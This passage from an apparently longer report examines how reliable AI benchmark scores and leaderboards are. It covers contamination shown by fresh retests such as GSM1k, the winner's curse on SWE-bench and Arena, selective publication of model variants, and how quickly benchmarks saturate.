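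Several checks suggest that the new problems are about as hard as the original GSM8k problems. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training data predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets, although this is probably a weak check because models that old could solve few such problems. Human checks can also miss what makes a question hard for a model. In the CIFAR-10 study, people had little extra trouble with the new images that were hardest for models.

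In the final version of the results, accuracy dropped by up to 8 points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on both tests. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models also had large drops in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models' developers had mainly been gaming GSM8k.

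A check for memorisation measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on the fresh questions, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorisation contributed to the inflated scores, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model can also overfit without seeing the test questions, for example by training on many close imitations of them.

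The leading models may have been contaminated even though their scores dropped only slightly. If a model has memorised a fifth of the questions and could solve 60 per cent unaided, memorisation adds 0.2 × 40, or 8 points. If it could solve 95 per cent unaided, the same memorisation adds only 1 point. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for just one model, and think Mistral Large more likely learned to solve such problems whether or not it had seen the test.

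Even overfitted models kept most of their ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size. Of the three parts of a score described earlier (ability, metric-specific gain and noise), ability was by far the largest.

Retests of language models also have to keep the prompt format fixed. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators between the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the choice changed the scores of three small open models by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o scored 78.6 per cent with "@" and 33.0 per cent with "?". Su and colleagues could make any of the models they compared rank first by changing the separator. An 8-point drop would mean little if the two tests used different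 formats, so Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt for both. They also had people read answers that the automatic grader might have missed, and this didn't change the main findings.

Fresh questions don't stay fresh for long. Zhang and colleagues had to send their questions to the companies whose models they tested, so they held some back in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, after which it could end up in training data as GSM8k had. The coding benchmark SWE-bench later had contamination problems too.

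A more recent partial retest found much less inflation. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, by adding new questions, correcting flawed ones and removing those that were public or too easy. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was 0.6 points, so a few models must have fallen much further than the rest. Removing easy questions would lower scores even if the old scores weren't inflated. Most of the old test was already private, so this result can't show how inflated scores on public tests are.

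### The October 2026 index revision

The new AA-Omniscience was part of version 5 of the Intelligence Index. This revision moved most of the index to private tests or held-out answers and widened the open-weight gap to 12 points. One open-weight model, GLM-5.3, fell from 44 to 32. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) concluded that the change had removed inflation from scores optimised on public questions. However, the revision also changed the subjects, difficulty and weights of the tests, so it is not a clear retest of the earlier scores.

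If private questions had exposed overfitting, the gap should be widest on the private tests. It was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public. The index is a weighted average, so one can calculate how much each test contributes to the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| | Weight | Private | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to gap |
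|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Five other tests | 50% | Mostly | | | about 0.5 |

The two public tests in the table account for nearly 7 of the 12 points and the two private ones for less than 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among all models on another public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

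Overfitting may still have contributed. Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers had little reason to tune for it before, and it may work as a fresh test even though it is public. The HLE-Diamond result is harder to explain by overfitting, because the benchmark is a selection from an older public exam, on which an overfitted model should do well. The selection may have removed faulty questions whose official answers only a model that had memorised them would give.

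Removing easy questions can also widen the gap between models' scores when their ability hasn't changed. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and the index now leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both solve all 30, their scores on the full test would be about 78 and 69 per cent, a gap of 9 points, compared with 16 points on the 40 harder questions that remain.

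Earlier revisions in 2026 provide a comparison. In January, according to The Decoder, the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests with harder ones. The June revision shifted the index towards tasks for agents. In September Artificial Analysis doubled the private share to 40 per cent, "to prevent gaming", and then made further changes later that month. These are some scores from before and after the June and September revisions:

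| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| June: Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| June: DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| September: Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| September: GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| September: Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57 | 44 | −13 |

Open-weight models fell noticeably more than closed models when Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the kind of task in June. In September, when the private share doubled, open and closed models fell by similar amounts. Three revisions with several changes each are not enough to establish the cause, but the results fit a real weakness of open-weight models at certain tasks better than overfitting alone.

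That weakness was visible before the revisions. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) put the best open-weight models only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 overall, but on the physics test CritPt they scored between 4 and 12 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.5. Easier tests in the index had partly hidden the difference.

Some results went the other way. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7, according to IT之家. With only 132 tasks, that difference could easily be luck. But if open-weight models in general had owed their standing to public questions, the closed model should have won clearly.

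### Which leads survive

Large leads have mostly survived retesting. In the ImageNet study, AlexNet was far behind the best models on both tests, and ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place. Small leads were much less reliable. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old images and tied on the new ones. GSM1k shows how unequal overfitting can change rankings, since a model that loses 8 points will fall behind any rival that had trailed it by less than 8 points and loses nothing.

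Rankings of language models may also be less stable than those of image classifiers. Su and colleagues cite Hardt's observation that models ranked in a surprisingly consistent order across datasets in the ImageNet era, whereas adding even weak models to a benchmark that combines many language tasks can reorder the leaderboard. A lead of a point or two on an old public test is therefore poor evidence that the model would also lead on a new one.

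## Leaderboard data: how much of first place is luck or selection

Writing new questions is slow and expensive, so most leaderboards never get the kind of retest described in the previous section. Their existing results can still show how much first place depended on luck, because they include how every model did on every task.

### The winner's curse on a 500-question test

Suppose ten models could each answer 75 per cent of an unlimited pool of questions. A test uses 500 questions from the pool, so each model's score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points. If the models' luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above 75, or about 78. On 500 new questions, the winning model should score about 75.

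This is the winner's curse, in which the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true level. The expected drop on new questions is the regression to the mean described earlier.

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so luck accounts for less of the difference between their scores. If the ten scores have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's average excess halves to 1.5 points. The winner's curse is also weaker when one model is far ahead. A model that is really ten points better than its rivals will win whatever the questions are, so its score will be right on average.

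### Estimating the inflation from existing results

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of the curse by building imitation tests from a real one. They draw tasks at random from the real test, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each drawn task, which preserves the correlation between models. They then compare the top model's score on each imitation test with its score on the full test. The average difference over thousands of imitation tests shows how much winning inflates a score.

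Imitation tests as long as the original would give too low an estimate. Two equally good models usually have slightly different scores by luck, and a full-length imitation treats that difference as real, so the race looks less close than it was. Xu and colleagues therefore draw fewer tasks, *m* out of *N*. The random variation is then larger compared with those accidental differences, and they scale the result back down:

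inflation ≈ √(*m*/*N*) × average of (winner's score on the imitation test − its score on the full test).

They applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software-repair tasks, as it stood in February 2026. Each of the 173 entries combines a model with the software that lets it work as an agent. With *m* = 268, the scaling factor is 0.73 and the estimated inflation is 0.9 points, or four to five tasks. Two entries tied for first at 79.2 per cent, and the correction lowers both to 78.3. The third-placed entry drops from 78.8 to 78.2, so the lead over it shrinks from 0.4 points, or two tasks, to 0.1 points.

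In the same imitation tests, the two leaders came first about 30 and 29 per cent of the time, and the third-placed entry 26 per cent. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculated a range covering at least 80 per cent of its simulated ranks, then grouped neighbouring entries whose ranges all had at least one rank in common. The top group has 13 entries, or 29 if the ranges cover 99 per cent.

These are some of their results for 14 benchmarks:

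| | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The corrections range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed 1 point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, more than one entry is in the top group. Small tests have the largest corrections, and halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the inflation comes from luck in the choice of questions.

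During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. These small increases may still be real, because the old and new records were both inflated, probably by similar amounts, and the inflation largely cancels out of the difference. But each one is only weak evidence that the new entry is better. Together, the 13 increases total at least 6 points, because their median was 0.8 and six of them were 0.9 or more. Luck in the final leader's score can explain only about one of those points.

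To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The winner's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. In simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true abilities were known, the winner's average inflation fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical error for a single winner fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the correction removes the average effect of luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average.

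The method assumes that tasks are independent random draws from one pool. The proof that it works also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them, and that *m* becomes a tiny fraction of *N* as tests grow. Here *m* is 268 and *N* is 500, so the split-half check is better evidence than the proof. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 software projects, so they aren't fully independent. A robustness check gave an inflation of 1.16 points with results on tasks from the same project allowed to correlate, compared with 1.12 for ordinary draws. Both differ from the headline 0.9, so the estimate is only precise enough to put the inflation at about one point.

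The correction also leaves out contamination, randomness in a model's answers, and developers' choices about which results to publish. Those choices caused a public dispute over the Arena leaderboard.

### How votes become ratings

The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ratings gives each AI model a strength π and predicts that model *i* will beat model *j* with probability

π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

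The operator looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to a scale on which doubling a model's strength adds 120 points. This method can compare two models that were never matched directly. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, then A should beat C four times in five.

A rating based on *n* votes against similarly rated opponents has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000.

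### Publishing the best of many variants

In early 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random Arena battles and tried to identify the anonymous models in them. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. A developer could see the private ratings of all its variants and publish only the rating of the one it released.

This creates a winner's curse within a single company. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, the highest rating would have been about 13 points too high on average with 3,000 votes per variant, and about 22 points too high with 1,000. When TechCentral (2026), a South African news site, checked Arena in July 2026, the top ten models were within roughly 30 points of each other, so an error of this size can raise a model several places.

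Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena, as the leaderboard's operators were called until January 2026, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy ratings still gains from the noise. With margins of about 20 points, the average gain from choosing between two identical copies is about 6 points, and the 17-point gap was larger than one should usually expect.

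The two sides disagree more sharply about how much testing many variants helps. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above the average, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten variants. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. Its own analysis gives a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard error above implies a boost of about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure.

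For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is over four times what chance alone would produce with 3,000 votes, so nearly all of the gain would come from real differences in which answers voters prefer. LMArena's estimate therefore mostly measures luck, while the simulation mostly shows the advantage of having many different variants to choose from.

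LMArena considers that advantage legitimate, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But Singh and colleagues show that a developer whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger rival by submitting several models when the rival submits only one. The programmer Simon Willison says the practice rewards gaming and hides how reliably a developer builds good models.

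The model that voters prefer may also differ from the one customers get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly released version.

### The value of Arena's data

Testing on Arena also gives developers prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30 per cent. Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. About 7 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

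Singh and colleagues tried to measure the benefit in the ArenaHard training experiment mentioned earlier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times for the same number of steps, each time with a different share of Arena data. GPT-4o judged each version's answers to 500 prompts against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
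|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The MMLU scores are also a weak control, because training on chat prompts is unlikely to improve multiple-choice answers, whether or not it makes a model better at chat in general. Chat prompts from a different source would have been a better test of overfitting.

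### Interests on both sides and changes since 2025

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began investigating because one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

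The operators also have a commercial interest. LMArena began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025, and it has since reported annualized revenue of $100 million.

Several of the criticisms preceded changes at Arena and may have prompted them. Arena's changelog records that in July 2025 the site strengthened its limits on repeated prompts, which remove about 10 per cent of votes, and began giving less weight to frequently shown match-ups. In September 2025 it began marking scores as "preliminary" for models that people had tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrived. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promises a public list of retired models and requires developers that release a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

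New votes gradually reduce the error caused by luck. If a variant's first 3,000 votes overstate its rating by 13 points, the error should fall to about 6.5 points after 6,000 total votes and 1.3 after 30,000. More votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that a developer chose because voters like its style.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Under a later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets a developer test multiple variants, sets no fixed limit and shares the results only with that developer.

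### How few votes can change first place

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest change to the votes that would put a different model first. They estimated how much removing or reversing each vote would affect the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing five votes or reversing three changed the leader. Changing thirty votes at random barely affected the overall ranking.

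Reversing three votes could swap the top two models, but this is less alarming than it sounds because they were practically tied and almost any small change could have swapped them. Each model takes part in about 1,800 votes on average. Reversing one vote between two models with that many votes changes the gap between them by roughly 0.8 points, so reversing three changes it by little more than 2. The standard error of the gap is about 12 points.

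Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, under which the lower-ranked model must overtake its rival by more than both margins of error. On average this took 13 times as many changes, though in several datasets it still took less than 5 per cent of the votes. Such a small share matters if someone is trying to rig the ranking, since they would choose votes carefully. Arena now discards votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, and votes from conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to.

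Arena also reports a range of ranks for each model. It calculates the best rank by counting only the rivals whose whole margin of error lies above the model's own, and the worst by counting every rival whose margin isn't entirely below it. On 11 February 2026, according to Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings*, an automated copy of the leaderboard, two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 and 1,503 points, and both had a range of 1 to 2. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly third with 1,486. Luck could easily have decided which version of Opus came first, but one of them would probably have come first anyway.

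### How long leaders last

Leads have been short on two major leaderboards. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. On Arena the average stay is about 35 days, according to the site's own analysis, summarised by Smith (2026). Former leaders typically left the top five within five months and the top ten in about seven.

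The top model sometimes changes within days. Singh and colleagues note that a Gemini model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, a new ChatGPT model overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. They see this as a sign that developers had several variants ready.

The scores and release dates published by Epoch AI give this sequence of leaders from August 2025 to April 2026:

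| Released | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147–156 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 147–157 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 151–160 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 152–161 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 154–164 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 155–165 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158–170 |

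Neighbouring intervals overlap heavily, so any single change of leader could be luck. The whole climb is much harder to attribute to luck, because the intervals of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro don't overlap.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index changed leaders at a similar pace in 2026. The table combines Artificial Analysis's announcements with scores from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*. The February change comes from *Gemini Takes the Lead*, and the April entry is inferred from GPT-5.5's score and release date.

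| 2026 | Leader | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 4.0 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 4.0 |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Early June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 4.0 |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 4.1 |
| Early August | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 4.1 |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 5.0 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon, then Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (Fable 5.2) | 5.0 |

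Scores from different versions aren't comparable, and even small technical changes can matter when leads are narrow. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top, but one model gained 2.7 points.

If models' abilities reverted to the mean, former leaders should do worse when people test them again. Arena's data can be used to check this because Arena keeps collecting votes. Claude Fable 5, the former leader mentioned earlier, scored 1,509 in early July 2026 and 1,504 on 22 November, when it ranked sixth. That drop is within the margin of error, and some drop is likely anyway because the winner's curse inflates a leader's early score. Fable 5 lost its lead mainly because higher-rated models arrived.

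Some apparent declines come from the scoring method. Arena's agent ratings used to depend on the average across the models being rated, so a model's score could fall simply because better models were added. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* records that on 18 November 2026 Arena tied these scores to a set of established models to prevent this.

The number of new leaders is also evidence of real progress on these measures. A rising record alone proves little, because the highest score so far can never fall if old scores stay fixed. But if new models were no better on average than old ones and scores differed only by luck, new records would become rare. The hundredth model would have a 1 per cent chance of setting one, and the four-hundredth a 0.25 per cent chance. Among 400 models released one after another, the last 200 would set only 0.7 new records on average. The 17 changes of leader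 on Epoch AI's index since February 2024 are far too many to be explained by luck alone. Some of the gains could still be specific to the tests, since developers may be getting better at preparing for them.

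## Surveys of many benchmarks: how quickly tests saturate and are replaced

The top model on a leaderboard can change within weeks. Benchmarks last longer, but the best models may score nearly the same on a test that separated the best models two years earlier, and developers then move to a harder one. Researchers have tracked this cycle across dozens and even thousands of benchmarks. Developers may stop using a test because models have mastered it, or for reasons that have little to do with ability.

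### Six general benchmarks

Researchers have used six tests in turn as a common yardstick. The first was ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark described earlier. GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, test understanding of English through several tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten answer options per question instead of four. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be at the edge of human knowledge.

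| | Published | Opening top score | Leaders hard to separate by | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (five guesses) | 2009 | 72% (2010 contest) | 2017 | about 98% (2017) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | mid-2019 | over 90 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | early 2021 | over 90 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 2024 | over 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 73% | late 2025 | about 90% (late 2025) |
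| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 9% | not yet | 68% on HLE-Diamond, a selection of its questions (October 2026) |

The dates in the fourth column are approximate. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, they mark when the best models overtook ordinary people who took the test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, point out that a test can still separate models that all do better than people, so overtaking people isn't the same as saturation. The scoring rule also affects how close a test seems to saturation. With five guesses per image, the best ImageNet models were within about 2 points of a perfect score by 2017, when the organisers ended the annual contest. With one guess, the best model in the 2019 retest by Recht and colleagues still got 17 per cent of the original images wrong.

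Benchmarks have not saturated at a steadily increasing pace. GLUE lasted a little over a year and MMLU nearly four, while Humanity's Last Exam still separates the leading models almost two years after its release. Part of the difference is in how well models scored at the start. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which guaranteed low initial scores and left a lot of room for improvement.

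Developers seldom run new models on retired tests, so this history can't show that each generation of models kept the skills of the one before. ImageNet provides some evidence that they did, since Akhtar and colleagues note that most new models score close to its ceiling.

### Benchmarks that never catch on

These six tests are unusual because nearly everyone used them. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks, using results from Papers With Code, then the largest public catalogue of its kind. Only 51 per cent had results from three or more dates, so by that standard about half never came into regular use.

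The catalogue had large gaps, however. To estimate their size, Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited 20 datasets. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers among the 7,595. The catalogue had 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

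Such gaps make benchmarks look less used than they were. If the catalogue had a one-in-three chance of including each result, a benchmark with results from six different dates would have fewer than three of them listed about two-thirds of the time. The share of benchmarks that never caught on is therefore probably below 49 per cent, though it's hard to say by how much.

Use was also very uneven. The top 10 per cent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and in computer vision the top 5 per cent did. Older datasets have had longer to gain users, but even among datasets with first results in 2018, about a fifth accounted for half of the use.

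Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from that year with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets came with their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. The popular datasets also covered more kinds of task, and half had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no visible difference. These comparisons don't establish what causes popularity, since a team that expects many users has more reason to build a leaderboard.

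Of the benchmarks, 654 had at least five records over at least a year, enough to draw a curve of the best score over time. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves in all. An algorithm sorted them by shape into three groups. The best score rose fairly steadily in 460 curves, as it did on ImageNet. It rose early and then flattened in 378, and stayed nearly flat for a long time before jumping in 241.

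A flat curve can mean that models have reached the test's ceiling, that the technology has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results. The curve's shape alone can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the method rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the record on one test goes from 60 to 70 to 71 per cent, and on another from 60 to 95 to 98. After rescaling, both curves make just over 90 per cent of their total gain in the first step and look almost identical, though only the second test is close to a perfect score.

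The 241 late jumps are a reason not to treat a plateau as permanent. In slides about their later study, Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as a test on which models were stuck until the technology changed.

### How research concentrates on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same catalogue to measure how far researchers on each task relied on the same few datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If papers used dataset *i* a total of *xᵢ* times, there are *n* datasets and the average is *x̄*, then

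*G* = Σ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of datasets, counting each pair in both orders. Koch and colleagues multiply this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct a bias in small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers have used one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The sum is 360 and the denominator is 800, so *G* is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Concentration rose more slowly in language tasks, and in some versions of the analysis it didn't rise there at all.

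Researchers kept making new datasets but often used datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, 62.5 per cent of the datasets were made for that task, yet those from other tasks accounted for 57.8 per cent of use. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

Some concentration on a few benchmarks is useful, because two models can only be compared directly if someone runs both on the same test. The need for comparison can also make a popular test more popular, because people choose tests on which others have published results, whether or not those tests best measure the ability. Koch and colleagues worry that this distorts the field's picture of its progress, especially when a dataset made for one purpose is used for another.

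More recent data show a similar pattern for large language models. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) found that the number of organisations making models had grown to over 160 by early 2025, but influence over benchmarks remained concentrated. They scored each benchmark by its citations and its popularity among programmers, then divided the score among its authors' institutions. These institutional scores had a Gini coefficient of 0.89, and three countries produced 83 per cent of benchmarks.

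The 0.89 isn't comparable with Koch's 0.60, which measures inequality between datasets within a task rather than between institutions. The 0.89 also relies on an AI model's guess at where each author worked, and Cebrian and colleagues didn't merge different spellings of the same institution. In their simulation, a faster supply of new benchmarks reduced concentration, but stronger penalties for overfitting had little effect.

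### An index of saturation

Ott and colleagues had no numerical test for saturation, and their data end before the release of ChatGPT. Akhtar and colleagues defined saturation and applied the definition to benchmarks for language models. They selected text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 technical reports published by developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages, and excluded any without a reasonably current leaderboard, which left 60 benchmarks.

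They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call this stagnation.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise in that gap. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the two scores, as fractions, and *m* the effective number of questions. The standard error of the gap is

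SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*],

and the index is

exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

If the five models are tied, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 where it was very high.

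The index captures only the first half of the definition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues' definition would place that closer to stagnation. The leading models therefore have similar scores on the 29 benchmarks but have not necessarily mastered them.

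### The choice of effective sample size

The headline result also depends heavily on *m*. A test with *n* questions would normally have *m* = *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of *n*. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

Suppose that the best model scores 92 per cent on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90. Using the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, as the number of questions gives a standard error of √(0.1636/31.6), or 7.2 percentage points. *R* is then 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions instead gives a standard error of 1.3 points, an *R* of 1.56 and an index of 0.09, which counts as low.

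The same calculation is possible for five real benchmarks, using the figures that Akhtar and colleagues published:

| | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √*n* | Index with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
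| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five count as highly saturated with the square root. With the full number of questions, only LiveBench does, and only just.

But using the full number would make the cut-offs far too strict. In the worked example, a gap of 1.56 standard errors is too small to pass the usual test of significance, which requires 1.96, yet the index of 0.09 counts as low saturation. If five models were equal in ability, luck alone would put the best and the fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, and the index would reach 0.7 only about once in 40 times. Using the square root partly makes up for the strict cut-offs by exaggerating the noise, but it exaggerates most for the largest tests.

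The formula understates the error in the gap by leaving out randomness in a model's answers, and overstates it by ignoring the models' tendency to fail on the same questions.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the choice of *m* mattered. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 per cent) stayed in the same saturation band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their index is therefore a reasonable guide to which tests are more saturated, but the "nearly half" figure depends mostly on where they set the scale.

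### Age, size and secrecy

Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9 per cent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. The 60 benchmarks were split into three age groups of about 20 each, so reclassifying two or three tests could remove the difference.

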